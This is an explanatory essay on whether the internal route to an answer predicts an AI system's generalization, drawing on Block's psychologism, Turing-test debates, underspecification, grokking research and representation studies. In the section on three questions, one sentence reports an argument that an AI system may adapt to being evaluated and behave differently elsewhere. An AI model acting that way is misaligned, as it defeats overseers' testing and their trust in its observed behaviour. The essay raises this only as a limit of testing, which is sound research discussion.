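# Does the internal route to a correct answer matter for predicting generalization?

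## What is meant by the route to a correct answer

An AI system's route to an answer is how the system arrives at it. One system may try many guesses and keep one that passes a check, while another reasons through a few steps, and both may return the same correct answers. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of mind disagree about how much this difference matters. Part of the dispute is about generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs that were not used to train, select or test the system. If the route helps predict generalization, knowing it would also help people judge how far they can rely on AI systems in untested situations.

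### Three examples and more than one rule

Suppose a hidden rule turns lists of numbers into single numbers. It turns [3,1,2] into 3, [5,4] into 5 and [9,2,7] into 9. "Return the largest number" fits all three examples. So does "return the first number", and so do less natural rules, such as a lookup table that stores only these three lists and their outputs. The rules differ only on new inputs such as [2,8], where the largest number is 8 and the first is 2.

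| Candidate rule | [3,1,2] | [5,4] | [9,2,7] | [2,8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return the largest number | 3 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| Return the first number | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Return the largest odd number | 3 | 5 | 9 | no answer |
| Look the list up in a table of three entries | 3 | 5 | 9 | no answer |

System A has a language model write 1,000 short programs, runs each one on the three examples, and keeps the first that reproduces all three outputs. System B makes a single attempt. It writes that the answer is always bigger than every other number in the list, concludes that the rule is "return the largest", and applies it. Both systems get all three examples right, and nobody can tell from the outputs alone which system produced them or which rule either system chose.

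System B's stated reason is true, but it does not favour "largest" over "first", because the answer is also always first in the list. System A has the same problem. Suppose its model writes a "largest" program in 30 of every 100 tries and a "first" program in 10, and no other program passes. The surviving program will then be a "largest" program three times in four. By Bayes' theorem, the examples do not change the odds between the two rules, because both rules give the observed outputs with probability one. In both systems, the choice comes from a bias the model already had.

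Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, use a similar puzzle, in which "select the smallest item" fits two examples and a third shows that the rule is "select the first item". Often there is no such third example. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, had a model write programs for the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles that each come with a few worked examples. They found programs that reproduced every worked example on 106 tasks, but on at least 38 of those the programs they submitted failed on the new input. The benchmark allows two attempts. The procedure solved 56 tasks when it stopped at the first program that fit, as system A does, and about 66 when it kept sampling until it had two fitting programs that disagreed about the new input.

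System B can also fail, by reasoning step by step to the wrong rule. In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave models short transcripts of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games and asked them to state the rules, some of which were normal and some invented. On one of the invented chess rules, models that answered without a reasoning phase, such as GPT-4o, were right 55 to 65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time. The figures are a poor guide to current systems, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025 and another language model graded the answers, but they do show that this kind of failure can happen.

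### How a language model produces answers and how software picks one

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Drawing a whole answer this way is called sampling, and because of it the same question can produce different answers on different tries. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such methods, describes the usual way to control the randomness, which is to divide each score s by a number τ, the temperature, so that a token's probability is proportional to exp(s/τ). When τ is near zero, the model nearly always produces its top-scoring token, and when τ is large,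 all tokens become almost equally likely.

Best-of-n means drawing n answers and returning the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer is a kind of verifier. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidate answers, such as unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a proof, or another language model for an essay. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a perfect verifier would have none. System A's verifier is the set of three examples. It has at least one false positive, because it accepts both "largest" and "first" and at most one of them is the hidden rule.

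Taking the most common answer is a simpler way to choose, but it can miss a correct solution that checking can identify. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) sampled 200 solutions to one competition mathematics problem from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only one reached the correct answer, 601, while 124 gave the answer 1, so a majority vote returned 1. When the same model checked each solution for errors, the correct one scored 98% and none of the 124 scored above 36%.

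The standard measure of what sampling can find is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then each fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail together with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, a hundred independent samples give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that real samples are often correlated, so they may all share one mistake, and that a correct answer among them is useless without a way to identify it.

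The formula also applies to one problem at a time, which matters when reading published figures. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the share of real software issues that a model solved from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved per sample, 250 samples would have solved practically all of them. Even an issue with a 1% chance per sample would have been solved within 250 samples about 92% of the time. So for most of the 44% that stayed unsolved, the model's chance per sample must have been below 1%.

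System B's written reason is a chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its final answer. The model first samples the reasoning from the question, then samples the answer from both. A model may do this because a user has asked for it, but developers now also train models to do it. Two training methods come up repeatedly below, reinforcement learning and distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones, which makes the rewarded outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of correctness, so the kind of test that system A runs while answering can also be used during training. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" or, more broadly, training any model to produce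 directly what a slower procedure produced.

### Four things that people call the route

When someone says that two systems reached an answer differently, the difference may lie in any of four places.

The procedure around the model is ordinary software that determines how many samples to draw, which verifier to run and what to return. It does not need access to the model's internals, and anyone with the code can read it. The written reasoning is the chain of thought, which is also readable but may not be accurate. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points out that this text is not necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model. The internal computation is the arithmetic that turns an input into scores for the next token. It consists of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, and researchers need special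 tools to find any structure in it. The training history is the record of the data, rewards and teachers that shaped the model before it received the question.

A model's method of answering can easily differ from the method that produced its training data. A developer could run system A on thousands of puzzles, collect the programs that passed, and train a new model on them. The new model would answer in one attempt, as system B does, but its training data would have come from sampling and selection.

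Systems A and B can also be combined. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) describes sampling about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and taking a vote among those that reproduced the puzzle's examples, usually three. This procedure is system A, but the instructions had the model reason step by step about the transformation before writing each program, so every sample also contained a small system B. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) describes a similar combination: the model proposes rules in words and turns them into programs, and the procedure returns a program that succeeds on all the examples. A claim such as "reasoning generalizes better than guessing" is therefore hard to assess until its author specifies whether it concerns the procedure, the text, the computation or the training.

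### Trusting an answer and trusting a system

If a sound proof checker has accepted a proof, someone can rely on it without knowing how it was produced. The same is true for a user who wants the output for one particular list and can check it. In both cases, the check justifies trusting the answer. Trusting a system, however, means expecting its next answer to be correct, perhaps on a question where the answer cannot be checked.

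Accuracy on individual items and on whole tasks can differ sharply even within one experiment. Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 tasks that involved translating made-up commands into sequences of actions. When the model answered each new item directly, it got 61.7% of the items right but did not get every item right on any task. When the researchers instead had it propose five rules, kept the one that best fitted the examples and let a separate program apply that rule, it got 86.6% of items right and 70% of tasks entirely right. A user who had checked a few of the direct answers and found them correct would still have had little reason to trust the next one.

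In System A, "the system" could mean either the surviving program or the whole search that produced it. If the owner keeps the program and uses it on every later list, future outputs depend only on that program, regardless of how many failures preceded it. If the owner reruns the whole search for each new puzzle, future outputs depend on the model's tendencies and the quality of the check.

### Three questions that people run together

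One question is whether the route to an answer determines if a system is intelligent. Test scores alone cannot settle this, because it depends on what "intelligent" means or ought to mean. Ned Block raised the question by imagining a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies.

Another question is whether the route adds predictive information to a record of test results. Let T be the record, R what someone knows about the route, and F the system's behaviour on some new input. The question is then whether, and by how much, P(F | T, R) differs from P(F | T). This is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of route and input.

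Knowing the route could improve predictions of accuracy only slightly and still matter a great deal for safety, if the errors it revealed were the dangerous ones. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from a familiar limit of software testing, that a finite set of tests establishes correct behaviour only for the execution paths those tests exercise. The paper argues that this limit is more serious when testing whether a system has acceptable aims, because the system may adapt to the evaluation and behave differently elsewhere.

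The three questions can be answered independently. Someone can believe that Block's machine is not intelligent and also that knowing its inner workings would not improve any prediction about its replies. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, thinks it is more productive to discuss what models can do than how they do it. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason" because she thinks people could then trust the systems. This is essentially a claim about prediction, which evidence can support or undermine.

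### Agreement on every input and agreement on a test

Suppose two systems give the same output on every possible input or, where chance plays a part, the same outputs with the same probabilities. Even full knowledge of their routes cannot help anyone predict a difference in their outputs, because there is none. Much of the dispute depends on this logical point. The routes might still matter to whether each system is intelligent.

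Agreement on a finite test is a much weaker condition. There are 1,110 lists of one, two or three digits from 0 to 9. "Largest" and "first" agree on all three of the original examples but disagree on 660 of these lists. A language model's input can be any text of many thousands of words, so a test can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

The problem is worst for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that differ systematically from those a system was trained or tested on. In the example, every tested list begins with its largest number, so [2,8], which does not, is out-of-distribution. Zhao proves a general version of this problem. Suppose some inputs never occur in training but do occur in use, and two possible true rules give opposite answers on those inputs but agree on all others. Both rules produce identical training data, so a learner trained only on those data must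 respond identically whichever rule is true, and it will be wrong under at least one of them.

Machine learning researchers call the practical form of this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows that the same training pipeline can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data (data set aside from training) but behave very differently in deployment. It documents this in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the number of ways to fit the same data that lead to different out-of-distribution predictions.

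Any forecast for [2,8] must therefore use information besides the three scores. For system A, that information is easy to get because its surviving program is a line or two of code, and anyone who reads it knows what it will return for any list. A neural network has no such code to read, and its chain of thought may not describe the computation that produces its answers.

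## The view that internal processing matters

On one view, whether a system is intelligent depends partly on the internal computation that produces its answers, so good answers alone never settle the question. The philosopher Ned Block called this view psychologism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) and defended it with a thought experiment about a talking machine. In its strict form, the view is that two systems could behave identically on every actual and possible input, and yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

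### A machine that looks up conversations

Block improves a behavioural definition of intelligence before attacking it. He starts with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, perhaps an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Someone who thinks behaviour determines whether something is intelligent could define intelligence as passing this test, but a machine might pass once by luck, so Block first replaces passing with a disposition to pass.

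Judges are another weakness, because they may reject a thinking machine for its odd style or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply in purely behavioural terms. Finally, a paralysed person, or one who pretends to be stupid, has no disposition to reply sensibly but could do so under other conditions. Block's revised definition of conversational intelligence is therefore the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those an interrogator might have typed but didn't.

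There are finitely many sequences of sentences that a person could type within an hour. Suppose a very large team goes through them, picks out those that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, chooses one and types its fourth sentence. To keep the replies consistent, the team might write down what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

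This machine can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, so it is intelligent by the repaired definition. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the tape, so the intelligence is the programmer's. Block concludes that the capacity for sensible replies is not enough for intelligence and that the processing behind them also matters.

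He compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also emits sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. That person hears each question before answering it, whereas the machine's programmers finish their work before the conversation starts. Only the machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly, so only the machine is a counterexample to the definition.

Another comparison is meant to show that people already think about intelligence in this way. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, copies the second's answer in his game against the first, and carries on like this. He appears to play brilliantly until someone learns the method, which he found in a comic book. (A colleague told Block that the story was true.)

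A footnote in Block's paper says that the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers at all, because its processing would still be of the most elementary kind. This rules out the idea, which both comparisons suggest, that the trouble lies in borrowing intelligence from someone else. Block also thinks that if engineers built in general principles of learning and problem solving, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's own. By this standard, learning from human writing would not show that a language model merely echoes people, since that would depend on what it does with what it learned.

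### Chauvinism and the number of conversations

One objection is that psychologism is a prejudice in favour of minds like ours. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, write for human journals and make films that humans enjoy, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He agrees that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism", but psychologism does not imply this. It rules out at least one kind of processing as a source of intelligence without requiring any particular kind.

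Block admits that he cannot say how rich a system's processing must be for it to count as intelligent. He compares his position to rejecting a definition of life because it counts paper clips as alive, which a person can do without having a better definition. That is a fair defence, but it leaves most real systems unclassified. A trained neural network does not search a tape of conversations, but Block's argument gives no test of whether the network's processing is rich enough.

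The other well-known objection is that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them make sense, and that an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

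Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is, and a single coherent counterexample refutes such a claim even if it is physically impossible. He adds that the machine might be more feasible than it looks, because the programmers could restrict the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or store the conversations as a branching tree so that shared openings appear only once. Other philosophers have since argued that the machine's physical size does count against his conclusion.

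Daniel Dennett suggested repairing the definition by requiring that the sensible replies come from a process that avoids this exponential growth. Block thinks this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also doubts that the repair works. If a system only has to postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his machine may qualify. If it has to avoid the growth altogether, humans may not qualify, because for all anyone knows human thinking also just postpones it.

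### What follows about untested inputs

Suppose that Block is right about intelligence. Does knowing how the machine works help anyone predict what it will do?

Learning about the tape does not change predictions about whether the machine will reply sensibly within the hour. Every reply in that hour is sensible by stipulation, so someone who knows only that much already expects a sensible reply in the fortieth minute. Reading the tape would reveal possible wordings, but the tape is itself a complete record of the machine's possible behaviour.

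In the sixty-first minute, the machine has nothing left to type because none of its recorded conversations is longer than an hour. An observer who had chatted with it for an hour and did not know how it worked would expect the conversation to continue. Let T be the hour of sensible talk, R the knowledge that the machine searches hour-long recordings, and F a sensible reply in the next minute. Then P(F | T) is high and P(F | T, R) is zero.

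Block plays down the time limit by pointing out that people die, so no human could pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years. That is a reasonable answer if the question is whether the machine is intelligent. For prediction, though, it matters a great deal where the limit falls, and we can't tell that from an hour of good conversation.

The length of the tape, rather than the machine's lack of intelligence, predicts the failure. Several of Block's own examples show that an unintelligent system need not fail in this way. The radio is not intelligent either, but it works for as long as someone is at the other end. Jones's trick works against any two grandmasters and any opening, and fails only when he has a single opponent. Block also imagines a computer that simulates a person by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. He thinks this computer is arguably unintelligent,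 but remarks that if it can run for an hour it may be able to run for a decade, because it only has to keep solving the same equations.

So "not intelligent" does not imply "will not generalize". That inference requires a further premise about how a system's processing affects its performance on new inputs. Block does not supply one, and his argument about the meaning of "intelligence" does not depend on it.

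Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that if a system solves a task by a general algorithm, there is some reason to expect it to succeed on cases nobody has observed. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". If the child compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results, a child who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. This prediction holds only if the new items enter the algorithm in the right place. A child who could not tell the arrows apart would fail even though the algorithm was intact.

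The premise also needs a restriction on what counts as implementing an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem about what follows if researchers may map a network's activity to an algorithm's steps in any way, however contrived. Under mild conditions, every network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for it, so knowing that a network implements a particular algorithm doesn't help predict how it will generalize. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the mapping must follow the way the system works, and that the right restriction may differ between brains and artificial networks. Experiments are then needed to determine whether real networks with equal scores differ internally in ways that affect how they handle new inputs.

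### Equal scores, different failures

Underspecification shows that real networks with equal held-out scores can behave differently on other tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* tested for it by training models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed (which sets a network's starting weights, among other things). The researchers then gave the models stress tests, which probe particular kinds of behaviour that an ordinary test does not isolate. Some compared accuracy across subgroups, some altered the data in a specific way, such as by adding noise to images, and some changed a single input to see whether the output changed as it should. In every application they examined, the results depended on such arbitrary choices.

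With underspecification, identically trained models fail differently from one another, whereas in a more familiar kind of failure they should all fail in the same way. As an example of the familiar kind, the paper describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. Ink was a useful cue in the training data, so any model trained to score well on those data would probably learn to use it and should then fail on unmarked skin.

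These results support half of the missing premise. Two models that agree on a test and disagree elsewhere must compute their outputs differently. But the researchers found the disagreements by running more tests, without looking inside the models. The only fact they controlled about the models' histories was the seed, and knowing that one model started from seed 7 and another from seed 8 does not tell anyone which will do worse on noisy images. A difference in route helps prediction only if someone knows which difference goes with which behaviour.

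### Networks that memorize and networks that compute

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out such a connection for a very small network. The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

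The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network treats numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. It gives each possible answer c a score built from waves of the form

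cos(w(a + b − c)), with w = 2πk/113,

where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. A wave reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. A single wave is a poor guide, because two wrong answers also score about 0.998. The network mainly uses five waves, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each has different runners-up, so when the network adds the five scores, the correct answer comes out ahead.

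The researchers checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. Deleting the five frequencies left the network no better than chance, while deleting everything else slightly improved its performance. They then applied the same deletions to the network at earlier stages of training.

| Epochs | Training pairs | Unseen pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | accuracy reaches 100% | low accuracy | memorized answers; the five frequencies play no part |
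| 1,400 to 9,400 | all correct | still low accuracy | the circle method develops alongside the memorized answers |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | all correct | accuracy rises to nearly 100% | the memorized answers disappear |

The last stage depends on weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training. The circle method gives the same answers as memorization with smaller weights, so weight decay pushes the network towards it. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalized. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how two-layer networks learn such waves.

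Early and late in training, the network gives the same correct answers on the training pairs but computes them differently, and the difference affects whether it answers the other 70% correctly. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from "rote memorization to principled understanding", which is close to how Block would distinguish his machine from a thinker. But memorization failed here only because the memorized table was incomplete. A table of all 12,769 answers would be right on every input the network can receive, just as Block's tape is adequate for the full hour.

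A test on unseen pairs can distinguish the early network from the late one without internal measurements. In the middle stage, however, accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved for some 8,000 epochs, and only internal measurements showed that the part of the network that would later solve them was improving. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to measure because they had already studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when accuracy would jump.

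### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that give the same output for every input. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns a colour, so running it on every pixel produces a picture, in this case of a skull. The picture therefore shows the network's entire behaviour, whereas nobody can display the entire behaviour of a language model.

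The two networks produce skulls that look the same. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by viewing 15 at a time and choosing the parents of the next generation, usually without a fixed target in mind. For the other, the researchers took an equivalent architecture with random weights and trained it to copy the skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce error.

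The researchers then drew a picture of how strongly each neuron responds at every pixel. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and the twelve layers before it contain irregular patterns, many of which look nothing like a skull. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, such as the two matching halves of the face, and entangled because parts that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

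Next, the researchers changed one weight at a time and redrew the skull. In the Picbreeder network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the face stayed intact. In the trained network, changing a weight smeared or broke the picture in ways that didn't correspond to anything recognizable. The researchers chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, and they also published the full set.

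The trained network may be orderly too, but in a way that single neurons don't show. This is a serious possibility because Geiger and colleagues describe a network whose algorithm became visible only after researchers rotated the space of its neurons' activity to look at combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues tried other combinations and still found disorder. They also shifted the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of units. The trained network's skull image again lost its structure, while the Picbreeder skull varied in sensible ways.

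The internal difference between these two networks doesn't help predict their current outputs, which match on every pixel, just as two systems might match for the whole of Block's hour. The networks behave differently when their weights change, as happens in further training. Kumar and colleagues expect fractured representations to harm generalization, creativity and later learning, but the skull example is mainly evidence about how a network responds to changes in its weights.

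Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the claim about later learning. One task was the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetric V. A small network can be built by hand so that a single weight sets the slope of both arms. Lehman and Stanley compared such networks with networks that had learned the V from data. They retrained both kinds on the right arm only, alternating between a new slope and the old one, and measured the damage to the left arm. The hand-built networks forgot much less, and Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage on pictures. However, if the new slope was too far from the old one, retraining broke the hand-built structure as well.

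The hand-built network for the V also generalizes to every number, while most networks trained from scratch on an interval give wrong answers outside it. But a network with orderly internals may still follow a rule other than the intended one. Lehman and Stanley point out that, between −1 and 1, the V is equally consistent with a triangle wave that goes up and down forever. A network could represent that wave in a perfectly unified way and still be wrong about x = 2, much as "return the first number" is a simple rule that fails on [2,8].

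People built the orderly networks discussed so far or selected them by taste, so something else about their origin could explain their advantage. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training instead. They added a second network to compress the first network's internal activity, and rewarded the first when its activity was easy to compress. On division modulo 97, a task much like the clock addition above, the network generalized about 12 times sooner than with weight decay alone. This is better evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because the researchers intervened on the internal activity. However, it comes from a toy problem in which one compact rule covers every case.

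### What remains conjecture for large models

Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models are fractured in the same way. Part of their evidence is that models behave inconsistently. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same sum with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace chosen items in a list of numbers but not chosen words in a sentence. These models are old, and each prompt was tried only three times. Kumar and colleagues also infer internal structure from behaviour, whereas a forecast would have to infer behaviour from internal structure. GPT-4 no longer made the counting error. It may have come to use one procedure for all objects, or it may have had more examples to cover the gaps, and its correct answers are consistent with both explanations.

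Studies of network internals give the hypothesis somewhat firmer support. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a model trained on Othello moves that tracked the board using many narrow rules, some of them specific to a few squares. They also cite an analysis that found a Claude model added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates of the two numbers. Such shortcuts may still work for nearly everything a user asks. If the hypothesis is right, failures should occur mostly where training examples are scarce, such as at the edge of current research.

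There is also evidence against the hypothesis. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences generated by several independent processes. In one setting, tracking all the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions of internal activity, while tracking them separately would take only 10. The paper concludes that the networks tend to learn the separate form, even with ordinary training and no weight decay. However, its data was designed to have a clean structure, which ordinary text may lack. The skull comparison is also hard to repeat with language models, because it began with two networks known to agree on every input, and nobody can check that for two language models.

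## The view that behaviour is enough

People judge whether a friend understands English by what the friend says and does, without inspecting the friend's brain. Behaviourism about intelligence makes this a principle by holding that a system's actual and possible behaviour settles whether it is intelligent, whatever produces that behaviour. A more modest claim, about prediction only, is that people can tell what a system will do next from a good enough record of what it has done, so learning how it reaches its answers adds little. Block used his talking machine to argue only against behaviourism about intelligence.

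### Fluency and faking

Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague, and in 1950 he proposed asking instead whether a machine could pass his test. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, quotes a plainer version that Turing gave on BBC radio in 1952. In that version, a machine answers a jury's questions while pretending to be a man. The jury judges many times, sometimes questioning a real man, so that jurors can't just say "machine" every time. Turing took passing as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary.

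The philosopher Michael Dummett held a similar view about language. If a Martian learned a human language, or a robot behaved in all the ways essential to a speaker, Dummett would credit either with implicit knowledge of what the language means, even if its internal mechanism was nothing like a human's.

Shieber explains the appeal of this view by contrasting a cold with fluency in Italian. People who reject Turing's test think intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause. Peter can cough and stay in bed to get out of school without having the germ. To people who accept the test, intelligence is more like fluency. If Pietro has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to say he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship.

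Block's machine, which answers from recorded conversations, seems to fake fluency. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, Ben-Yami (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. If Ben-Yami is right, Block has not described two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence, and Block's example supports a version of behaviourism. Ben-Yami credits Wittgenstein with the thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

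In John Searle's Chinese Room, a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, and people outside take him for a native speaker. Ben-Yami (1993), in *A note on the Chinese room*, points out that the man could not correctly answer "What is the time?", as a real speaker can. Block's tape has the same weakness, because the programmers finished it before the conversation began. One such question would not expose the machine, since a person without a watch can sensibly say that he doesn't know. But someone who never knows the time, the weather or the morning's news would soon seem odd.

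The obvious fix is to give the machine senses. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, describes a human body controlled by an enormous set of spreadsheets. Each row lists a possible state of the body's sense organs, the movement to make in response, and the sheet to open next. This machine could look at a clock and tell the time. The spreadsheets are designed to make the body behave exactly as it would with its original brain, so no mistake in its speech could reveal the difference.

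Ben-Yami considered several ways to give Searle's room the missing ability and concluded that the room would understand in each case. Pelczar accepts a similar consequence, because he identifies cognitive properties with the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs and treats the wiring in between as irrelevant. Block would say that the spreadsheets are no more intelligent than the tape. I doubt that further examples can settle this, because each side already knows how it would judge them.

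"What is the time?" is a purely behavioural test, because anyone can ask the machine without opening it up. But it is a good test because the tape was finished in advance, and a tester who didn't know about the tape might never think to ask it.

### How much a table can hold

People predicting real systems can ignore a machine that is only logically possible, which gives those who think behaviour is enough a better argument.

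Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, replaces the Chinese Room with a Summation Room, where a person who cannot add is given twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sum. The person could look up the answer in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on through all twenty numbers. That makes 10^200 entries, while Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A book with only 10^20 of the answers would be physically possible, but the chance of it covering a randomly chosen list would be 1 in 10^180.

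Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table of sums for pairs of single digits and instructions for combining the results. To add 7 to 058, the person looks up 7 and 8, finds 15, and keeps the 5. They then look up the 1 with the next digit, 5, and find 06, which gives 065. The person gets the full sum by repeating this down each column, from right to left.

Levesque says that a person who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if that person has never heard of addition. Part of the reason is that one more page would make Book B work for lists of any length. Book A stops at twenty numbers, and each extra number would make it ten billion times longer. The argument works only for tasks too large for a table. Levesque concedes that if the whole task were to add two ten-digit numbers, a device that stored all 10^20 answers could do it in one step, and nobody would need to know how to add.

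A language model with 10^12 parameters at 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Block's list has 10^1500 entries, so even at one bit per entry the model is too small to hold it by a factor of more than 10^1486. The model also couldn't store a table of sums for all pairs of numbers with up to seven digits, because there are 10^14 pairs and it doesn't have even one separate bit for each. If it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be using something that many pairs have in common.

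A system with B bits of storage has 2^B possible settings, but there are 2^N ways to answer N yes-or-no questions. When N is much larger than B, the system can store only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of answers. If it still gets nearly all the answers right, the right answers must follow patterns, and the system must have captured some of them. Broad success is therefore evidence about a system's internals, even if nobody has inspected them.

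Shieber shows that a short test of random questions can establish a general capacity, with a small and known risk of error. A tester draws k questions at random and passes any system that answers at least 75% of them sensibly. A system that could handle less than half of all possible questions would pass with a probability below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and 1 in 10^27 for a thousand.

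Behavioural tests can also expose a memorizer, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) estimates that speech carries about 16.7 bits per second, so a store of S bits can cover every conversation for only about log₂(S) ÷ 16.7 seconds. He calculates this limit for several machines, and the same formula gives a limit for the language model.

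| Memorizing machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| As large as the universe, with one bit in every smallest physical volume | 37 seconds |
| The same density, but small enough to fetch its replies in time | 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |
| A language model with 10^12 parameters at 16 bits | 2.6 seconds |

At 200 words a minute, 2.6 seconds is about nine words. Shieber grants that Block's machine is logically possible. He claims only that anything that passes several unrestricted tests of a minute or more is almost certainly not such a machine.

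All this rules out a complete table, but many partial rules that work on the tested range and fail outside it remain possible. A compact rule can share structure across cases and still have the wrong structure, as with "return the first number".

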